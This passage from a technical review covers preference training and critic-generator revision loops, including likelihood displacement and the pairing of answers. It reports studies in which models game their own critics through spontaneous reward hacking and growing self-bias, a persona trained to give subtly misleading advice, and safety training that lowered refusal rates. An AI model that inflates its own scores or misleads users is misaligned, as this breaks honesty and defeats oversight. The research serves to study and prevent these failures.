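After its first round on outside answers, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from its own answers but only 3.0 from more outside answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers early in preference training and good answers of its own later. A weak generator may never write an answer good enough for the judge to pick. Feedback from a critic could help, because the generator would get outside guidance and still write the answer itself. The experiment measured helpfulness, so the right order for a safety principle could be different.

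### Open Character Training: an apparent counterexample

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used direct pairs from two models and got the behaviour they wanted. They trained three small chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately misaligned one. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements.

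GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, received the constitution and wrote the chosen answers. The target model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and these ordinary answers became the rejected ones. As in the direct pairs of the safety experiment, the author alone determined the label. The researchers added two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}+0.1\,\text{NLL}(y_w)$$

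KL is a per-token penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for diverging from the reference model. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, an imitation term like the one Chen and colleagues added.

In a second stage, each target model wrote 12,000 texts in its new persona and learned to imitate them. Of these, 10,000 were reflections on its own character, and 2,000 were conversations with a copy of itself.

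The researchers tested how well the personas held up by starting a conversation with an answer from the original model, then asking the trained one to continue. A classifier tried to recognise the intended persona, with 1 as a perfect score. Its score rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the second stage for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained models more coherent than the DPO-only versions in 75 to 88 percent of comparisons, but it had also written the chosen answers, so its preferences may be biased.

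Maiya and colleagues found little loss of general ability, except in models with the misaligned persona, but some individual scores changed considerably. For example, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 percent with the "flourishing" persona, which is meant to tell hard truths.

These results conflict less with the safety experiment than they seem to, because a persona consists largely of style. If the target learns from the pairs to sound like GLM 4.5 Air playing a sarcastic assistant, it has learned most of what the developer wanted. But a model trained on a safety principle has failed if it copies the teacher's wording and still gives the harmful instructions. Maiya and colleagues did not measure attack success, so their models could have the same weakness.

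The misaligned persona shows that a model can still learn from the content of preference pairs when the two answers come from different models. Its constitution calls for advice that seems helpful but misleads the user, and many of its chosen answers contained subtle mistakes. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent after training on this persona, and to 64.1 percent after training on the flourishing persona. The teacher and the target were the same in both cases, so authorship cannot explain the difference. The misaligned model had learned something about giving wrong answers, though the second stage may have contributed to this.

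The extra loss terms may also have helped. Once a shortcut has brought the DPO loss close to zero, the NLL term still trains the target to reproduce the whole chosen answer, including its content, and the KL term limits how far the target can drift. The evidence that these terms helped is weak, because Maiya and colleagues do not compare their results with plain DPO. In *AIPO*, Shen and colleagues found that adding an NLL term to plain DPO made little difference to performance, but their pairs were in the target's own words, so they offered less of a shortcut.

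The second stage trained the models on text they had written themselves, which fits the order Sun and colleagues recommend. This stage raised the persona scores by 0.11 to 0.20, so the two-author pairs alone cannot explain the full method's success.

Researchers could test whether the teacher needs to write the chosen answers by having GLM 4.5 Air give feedback on the target's attempts at a persona and letting the target revise them. They could then train one copy of the target on those revisions and another on GLM's own answers, using the same prompts and loss. This would separate the effect of GLM's advice from the effect of its wording. For a safety principle, the comparison would need to include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar.

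## Likelihood displacement: how different the two answers should be

When one model writes both answers in a pair, the label is harder to guess from style, but the answers are also more alike. If they are too alike, DPO can make the chosen answer less likely even as its likelihood relative to the rejected answer rises, as happened in Hugging Face's training run. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

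Suppose the target model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 before training and −55 after, and the rejected answer −52 before and −75 after. The shifts are −5 and −23, a difference of 18. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to $-\ln\sigma(1.8)$, or 0.15. The chosen answer is now about 148 times less likely than before training, because $e^5\approx148$, even though the loss has improved.

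The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. This does no harm if those are different wordings of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if they are much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

### Where the lost probability goes

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues asked three small models to answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to give the chosen word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

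| Model | Chosen and rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Forms of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "Yes", "yeah" and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
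| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "no", "never" and other forms of "sure" |

The size of the drop in the preferred answer's probability does not show whether the drop did harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but to other spellings of the same word. When the preferred and rejected words meant nearly the same thing, some of the lost probability went to a word with the opposite meaning.

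This happens because of how a model scores tokens. It stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token and turns the prompt into another vector. To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives their inner product. DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Anything the two tokens' vectors have in common cancels out, and if any other token's vector points the same way as the difference, its score also rises.

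In an invented example, each token has two numbers. The first measures how affirmative the word is and the second how mild. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-3,1)-(-4,0)=(1,1)$, and training moves the prompt's vector by half of that, $(0.5,0.5)$.

| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−3, 1) | −1 | 85% | 45% |
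| Never (rejected) | (−4, 0) | −2 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | (3, 1) | +2 | 5% | 53% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has fallen. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer. The subtraction removed the negative meaning that the two words share and left only a "less negative" direction, and "Yes" lies much further in that direction than "No". If the pair had been "Yes" over "No", the difference would have been $(6,0)$, which favours affirmative words. Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which the example leaves out.

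For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the vectors that the target model computes as it reads each answer. They call it CHES, short for centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the model's vector just before token $k$ of the chosen answer, and $h^l_k$ is the same for the rejected answer. Angle brackets denote the inner product, and double bars denote a vector's length. The first term measures how much the two answers overlap inside the model, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's overlap with itself. If the chosen answer's vectors add up to $(3,1)$ and the rejected answer's to $(3,0)$, the score is $9-10=-1$. If the rejected answer's vectors add up to $(0,3)$ instead, the score is $3-10=-7$. A higher score means the answers are more similar and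 the risk of displacement is greater.

The researchers tested CHES by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by their scores and training models on groups of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so a developer cannot use that count to find the risky pairs. Computing CHES takes only one pass over the data, but it requires access to the target model's internal vectors.

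### When both answers are refusals

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and the researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70 percent of the prompts.

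After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No pair ranked a non-refusal above a refusal, so the labels did not train the models to comply. Choosing randomly between answers of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two non-refusals.

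A generator that refuses to write a bad answer can produce such a pair, and training on that pair could be worse than wasting the prompt. This is another reason for the critic to check the bad answer too.

The result seems to conflict with the safety experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which models trained on their own answers were the safest. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of several answers, which may have left fewer pairs of two refusals. Their models had also just been trained on 50,000 safety examples, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

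Razin and colleagues found three ways to prevent the fall in refusals:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but with more pairs the rates fell again.
- **An imitation term.** Adding a term like the one in Chen and colleagues' loss also stopped the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
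- **Different answers.** They replaced the models' own answers with human-labelled ones from a varied group of models, and the chosen answers then became more likely.

The filter used a version of the score adjusted for length. Almost all the inner products in the score are positive, so a long rejected answer raises it regardless of content. Without the adjustment, the filter would favour pairs with longer chosen answers, and the target model might learn to write longer answers.

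Discarding at least 85 percent of the pairs wastes most of the computation used to generate them. A developer who asks for a bad answer can instead aim for a clear difference between the two answers from the start, but still has to decide how large it should be.

### Small edits that improved a model

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends small differences between the two answers. In its method, CLAIR, the target model writes an answer and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the chosen one. In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, and the answer says at one point that two are in Paris. The revision corrects this to three and keeps most of the outline.

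The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo made the revisions. The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. They measured contrast by the share of distinct tokens the two answers have in common and by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. They then trained the model with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero. The last two columns show the best change, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45 percent before training.

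| How the pair was made | Shared tokens | Edits | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises the target's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| A judge picks between two of the target's answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| A judge picks between other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer beats the target's | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

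The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, GPT-4-turbo supplied the chosen answer and the target model the rejected one, but in the last row GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer instead of a revision. That lowered the score by more than 5 points with DPO and more than 9 with APO-zero. Training the model to imitate the fresh answers, with no rejected answers, raised its score by 2.45 points, so the fresh answers themselves were not bad. The drop came from contrasting them with the rejected answers, probably because the two differed in many ways unrelated to quality, including signs of who wrote them.

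APO-zero judges each answer's shift separately:

$$\text{loss}=-\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_l)\big)$$

In the worked example, the chosen answer's shift was −5 and the rejected answer's was −23. At that point, DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with the same weight, 0.14. APO-zero gives the chosen answer a weight of 0.24 and the rejected answer only 0.08, because the rejected answer has already fallen far. The rest of APO-zero's training therefore mostly makes the chosen answer more likely again. On held-out pairs, APO-zero kept the chosen answers' probability higher than DPO did.

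With DPO, CLAIR's small edits had no advantage over judged pairs of the model's own answers. With APO-zero, the size of CLAIR's advantage is uncertain. The figures are the best of 18 checkpoints, so they somewhat overstate performance. On a second set of questions from the same test, CLAIR's lead over judged pairs with APO-zero shrank from 3 points to 0.6.

These results are compatible with the refusal experiment. CLAIR's revisions shared only slightly more tokens with the originals than two separate answers by the same model did, so the edits were larger than they sound. The revisions also corrected errors, whereas one refusal was not usefully better than another. The best CLAIR result also came from a loss that counteracts displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not measure how similar the answers were inside the model, so it is unclear whether their pairs would have had high CHES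 scores.

### How good each answer has to be

A pair can teach the target model something even if the model could already write a better answer than either of the two. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

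| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

With imitation, the model moved towards the number of headings in the examples. With DPO, it learned to use more headings, even though the answers it trained on had fewer than its own, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. A difference of one heading per pair was enough to cause this. If a loop's aligned answers consistently have slightly more headings, caveats or apologies than its bad answers, the target model could exaggerate those as well.

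Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. They used answers from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as chosen and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, without a judge. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. Its average score over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

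A simplified mathematical model explains how this is possible. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier matches the perfect one, from 0 for guessing to 1. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,n>0,$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the worse one. The number $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. For a student that is right 80 percent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time, the first term is about 0.096, so training helps if $n$ is below about 0.12. If each classifier has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition, because unrelated errors rarely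 line up. Real language models often make similar mistakes, so this figure may not apply to them.

#### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues also trained the target model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, whose answers GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5. Larger gaps in average rating gave better results up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The target model got worse when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected answers all became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is most harmful when both answers are much better than the target's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

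A strong generator could cause this problem for a weak target model if its bad answers are only slightly worse than its aligned ones. But the 0.55 points are an average for general quality, so a developer cannot use them as a threshold for honesty or harm.

The preferred answer in a pair can also be better in general quality but worse in safety. The best general data set, which preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 1.5-billion one, lowered the target's average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7 percent. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so the pairs may have taught the target to prefer less safe behaviour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs from two Llama models also lowered resistance, to 82.0 percent, even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak than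 the smaller one. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1 percent, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the prompts shared by all these data sets may be partly responsible. Whatever the cause, a critic for a safety principle should compare the answers on that principle and not on overall quality.

#### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

A developer can widen the gap between the two answers by improving the aligned answer or by making the bad one worse. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that improving the chosen answer helps far more. They started from the same Tülu model and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. On UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the worst answer as the rejected one and improving the chosen answer from the second-worst to the best raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8 to 36.5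 percent. When they kept the best answer as the chosen one and lowered the rejected answer from the second-best to the worst, the win rate rose only from 33.6 to 36.5 percent.

Those changes affect both the quality of the chosen answers and the gap, so Pan and colleagues also tested each separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Revising the aligned answer again should therefore help more than making a bad answer even worse.

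Their theory also shows why other differences matter. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, and training could reach the lowest possible DPO loss, the result would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an answer among the chosen and the rejected answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. An answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones would gain a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ over an answer that is equally common in both. Real training stops long before this point, but the formula gives the same warning as the headings experiment: a modest but consistent difference can have a very large effect.

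The two studies disagree about how much the chosen answer's quality matters. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving it beyond the target model's own level, while Pan and colleagues found that further improvement kept helping. The disagreement may come partly from the tests they used. Pan and colleagues' clearest gains were on AlpacaEval, where a model judges conversational answers, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, most of which measure knowledge or skill. Both found that widening the gap between the two answers helps little once it is large enough.

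#### Dropping the pairs that differ most

Of its pairs of answers written with and without a hint, *G-Zero* discards the half in which the hint made the largest difference. It measures this by how much less likely the unaided answer becomes once the hint is in the prompt:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\ln\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $h$ is the hint, $a_t$ is token $t$ of the unaided answer and $T$ is its length in tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −0.80 without the hint and −0.86 with it, $\delta$ is 0.06. A high $\delta$ can mean that the hint gave away the solution, or that the answer written with the hint is so unlike the model's usual writing that training on it would be unstable.

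The evidence for this filter is weak. The average score of Qwen3-8B-Base was 33.95 before training. It rose to 34.96 with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half. The upper half gave the best conversation score, and the middle 60 percent gave the best mathematics score. Also, $\delta$ measures a change in probability, not a difference in quality, so a pair with a high $\delta$ does not necessarily have a terrible rejected answer.

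The lower half includes pairs with a $\delta$ close to 0. *G-Zero* keeps them because the two answers still use different words, but differences in wording did not predict displacement in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. A developer who adopts this filter should check separately that the chosen answer is better.

### Making the bad answer differ on the principle

None of these studies used answers that a model had written to break a principle, so applying their results to such answers is an inference. The bad answer should clearly break the principle, so that training pushes the target model in a useful direction. The results are another reason to match the bad answer's length, tone and layout to the aligned answer's, because the target model can exaggerate even small differences.

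The table applies this to the houseplant example. In each case, the chosen answer is the revision that states the $2 loss on every box.

| Rejected answer | What the target model might learn |
|---|---|
| States the loss just as plainly in other words | Nothing about flattery, and the lost probability could go to flattering answers |
| Has the same length, tone and layout, but praises the plan and leaves out the loss | To state the loss |
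| Praises the plan at twice the length, with headings and emojis | To write short, plain answers, and perhaps to state the loss |

The answer in the second row could share most of its text with the chosen answer, and the two might then be similar enough inside the model to cause displacement. The one-word experiments suggest that this displacement would do less harm than displacement from a pair of two honest answers. When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" over "No", the lost probability went to other words with the chosen word's meaning. In the houseplant example, it might go to other honest answers. But a paragraph of business advice is very different from a single word, so a researcher would have to test this by editing the same bad answer to different degrees and training a model on each version.

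Until someone does, it is a sensible precaution to use a loss that keeps the chosen answer likely, either APO-zero or DPO with an imitation term. The developer should also record the average log-probability of the chosen answers on held-out pairs during training, because displacement doesn't show up in the loss or the share of correctly ranked pairs. If that average falls, the developer can sample new answers from the target model and have the critic score them against the principle. High scores would suggest that the probability has moved to other good answers. If the samples have become more flattering, the developer should stop training and look for pairs in which both answers were honest or both were flattering.

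## Iterative self-refinement: scores that rise without better answers

Revising an answer until the critic's score is high enough works only if higher scores mean better answers, but repeated revision can raise the score without improving the answer. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model kept giving high scores to the essays it was revising while human readers' scores fell. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score improves but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. This usually happens in training, but here the model's weights never changed.

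### Five rounds of essay editing

Pan and colleagues started with 23 human-written personal essays for college applications. The same model was both critic and generator, with one prompt for scoring an essay and giving written feedback and another for rewriting it. Both prompts contained the same rubric, which asked for scores from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and for an overall score. The researchers ran five rounds with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4.

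Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same series. An "offline" critic also scored every version. It was the same model, but it saw one essay at a time without the conversation, and its scores did not affect the revisions.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. During revision, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's held steady. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. The offline critic's scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 seems to have overrated the essays only within the conversation that produced them.

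The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The gap appeared when both roles saw the same number, and it was larger with three. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though 23 series of essays per setting may be too few to detect a small gap. GPT-4 overrated its essays less than GPT-3.5 did, and the human scores for GPT-4's essays rose in the later rounds. This is consistent with larger models being less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to show that size is the reason.

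#### Why this needs no training

The critic's feedback goes into the generator's prompt, so each round gives the generator a better description of what the critic scores highly. In one published series of revisions, the essay is about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team by inspiring people instead of forcing them. The critic's feedback was to reflect more deeply on the broader meaning of the experience. The generator added two sentences about inspiring others, which repeated the essay's stated moral, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

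In the next round, the generator returned an apparently unchanged essay, but the critic lowered the depth score to 8 and the detail score from 9 to 7. Some changes in a critic's scores therefore don't come from changes in the answer.

### Bias that grows over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own work:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat q_i-q_i)$$

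Here $\hat q_i$ is the score a model gives its own answer $i$, $q_i$ is the answer's true score, and $n$ is the number of answers. The researchers had six models revise translations for up to ten rounds, and ran some of the models on mathematics and a writing task with required words. They mostly used automatic measures for the true score, but one graduate student checked 50 translations from Yoruba from before revision and 50 from after. Translation scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation.

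| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations. In one example, the correct translation mentions "4-month-old mice" that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two revisions later, the translation still described four rats developing diabetes, in slightly different words. The human rater scored it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

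Bias can also grow while answers improve. In the writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2 percent to about 20 percent by the fifth round, but the model's own estimate of its progress rose faster.

Each step showed the model only the latest answer or feedback, so bias can grow without a long shared history. Style may be one cause. When the models paraphrased another system's translations, they overrated the paraphrases more than the originals, partly because their scores did not reflect the quality lost in paraphrasing.

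### Chance at a noisy threshold

A flawed answer can also pass by luck. Suppose an answer deserves a 7, the threshold is 8, and the critic's scores vary around 7 with a standard deviation of one point. The answer has a 16 percent chance of passing each time the critic scores it. Over five independent scorings, the chance of at least one pass is $1-0.84^5$, or 58 percent.

Here the same flawed answer gets five chances to be accepted. A loop comes close to this when its revisions change only the wording. Writing a fresh answer after every rejection, by contrast, leaves the precision of the accepted answers unchanged if all prompts are equally hard.

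Averaging several scores reduces the effect of luck but not of gaming. The next table adds an answer that also deserves a 7 but averages 8.5 because it has picked up features the critic overvalues.

| Answer | Passes one scoring | Passes at least one of five | Average of five scores passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves 7, average score 7 | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| Deserves 7, average score 8.5 | 69% | Over 99% | 87% |
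| Deserves 9, average score 9 | 84% | Over 99% | 99% |

Averaging almost eliminates the lucky passes, but it makes the gamed answer more likely to pass than a single scoring does. A developer can tell the two problems apart by scoring accepted answers several more times in new conversations. If the average falls below the threshold, the answers probably passed by luck. If it stays high but people rate the answers at 7, something in the answers is inflating the critic's scores.

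The critic may have been too generous from the start, which is a different problem from gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) suggests subtracting the gap between critic and human scores that existed before optimization. For example, if the critic gives first drafts a 6 and final answers a 9, while human raters give them a 5 and a 6, the gap grows from 1 point to 3, and only the 2 added points arose during revision.

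Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers also inflates scores. An unbiased critic with the same one-point noise would overrate the winner of 4 equally good answers by about 1 point on average, and the winner of 32 by about 2. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models picked their own best translation. Llama 2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Their revision loop kept a new translation only if the model scored it higher, so lucky scores may also explain some of the growth in bias during revision.

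### What a different critic changes

A separate critic that sees each answer in a new conversation should avoid the inflation in the essay experiment, since even GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human readers' under those conditions. A critic from another model family should also favor the generator's style less. But the generator can still infer from the critic's feedback what earns a high score, some answers will still pass the critic's threshold by luck, and the critic may overvalue the same features as the generator.

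A model trained on its own judgments can learn to accept more of its answers without getting more of them right, as Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou made preference pairs from the accepted and rejected answers and trained the model on them with DPO. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 percent of its answers, up from 72 percent, but still only about 20 percent were right. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the pairs instead, the acceptance rate did not become inflated.

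After the first round of training, other critics were also more likely to accept the wrong answers, though none of them had been used to choose the pairs.

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

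The loop had no written feedback, so it is evidence about training on pairs that a critic selects, not about revision. It also used a deliberately weak generator, because Zhou had told the model to answer without reasoning first. With $a$ for the generator's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ for the shares of right and wrong answers that the critic accepts, the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

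$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-a(1-t)\leq 1-a.$$

If a generator is right 20 percent of the time, the gap can be at most 80 points, and the measured gap was 74. When the model could reason, it was right about 84 percent of the time and the gap was only 9 points. The risk is therefore greatest for principles that the generator often fails to follow.

#### Evidence from newer models

None of the newer studies repeats the essay experiment with a recent model and human readers, but several test parts of it. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming problems in which two of the tests had the wrong expected output. In each round the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program. Both models sometimes abandoned correct programs to satisfy a wrong test, and their success rates fell below those of their first attempts. Claude's success rate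 kept falling over the rounds, although it had risen steadily when all the tests were right.

Recent models also make good use of accurate feedback. In *RefineBench* (2025), the best model at refining answers without outside feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3 percent. When the feedback specified what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3 percent by the third round. The critic's mistakes do more harm when the generator follows feedback this closely.

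Models don't favor their own work in every task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections that a program had verified, such as adding a required word. The models rejected 15.3 percent of corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4 percent of the same corrections, a difference that could be due to chance. The test covered 85 drafts by four mid-range models and didn't include judgements of tone or values.

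### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### A cap on rounds

Early rounds usually bring most of the benefit. In *GIER* (2025), a study of self-refinement, a measure of the relevant evidence in answers rose by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7 percent in the first three rounds and by 0.1 percent in the fourth, then fell by 0.9 percent in the fifth. Capping the number of rounds also gives answers fewer chances to pass by luck, though it cannot prevent gaming that starts in the first round. Critics trained to give useful feedback may justify a higher cap.

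Developers cannot count on the generator to stop revising by itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models proposed and tested changes to themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72 percent of its proposals and always settled on a final version, while GPT-4o rejected less than 4 percent and rarely settled on one.

#### A fresh context for the critic

The offline critic in the essay experiment is the best evidence for this remedy. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) adds weaker support. In its test, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 planted errors and was scored on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided. It scored 28.6 percent when it reviewed the work in a new session and 21.7 percent on a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, not significantly worse than the new session.

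Even with a fresh critic, the generator retains earlier feedback. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one model rewrites prompts and another grades the changes. The first model retains earlier objections when it retries, which helps it address them but also lets it adapt to the grader instead of the task. A developer could show the generator only the latest feedback, but bias still grew when Xu and colleagues did this.

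#### A second critic that gives no feedback

The generator cannot adapt to a second critic that scores the answer but never sends feedback. Adding this critic also makes an answer less likely to pass by luck. If both critics have independent one-point noise, the answer that deserves a 7 has a 2.5 percent chance of passing both on each try, or 12 percent over five tries.

Errors that both critics miss remain. Zhou also trained a model on pairs chosen by three critics together, then tested it with a separate critic, Qwen3-14B, that had no part in the training. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56 to 85 percent.

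Changing how the critic judges worked much better than adding critics. Zhou had the original Qwen3-4B write its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. It then accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when Zhou only instructed it to recompute the solution. On programming problems, writing an answer first helped larger critics but made a 1.7-billion-parameter critic worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

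Calculating the profit on each houseplant box before reading the answer would apply the same idea, but Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future research. When a program can check a requirement, the program's result should override the critic's approval, as in Wahi's system.

#### Human spot checks

Human scores revealed the problem in the essays and confirmed it in the translations, so they are the most direct check on a critic, but they are imperfect. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) found that neither human reviewers nor the model was consistently better. Which one was better depended on the quality they were judging and changed over time, so the paper argues for keeping both and auditing them.

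The sample should include first drafts and answers that passed only after several rounds, without telling the raters which are which. Rating the drafts shows how lenient the critic's scores were at the start, and the late passes are the most likely to result from luck or gaming the critic. If raters find 10 flawed answers among 100 accepted ones, the true share of flawed answers among all accepted ones is probably between 6 and 17 percent.

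#### Stopping when only the loop's critic sees progress

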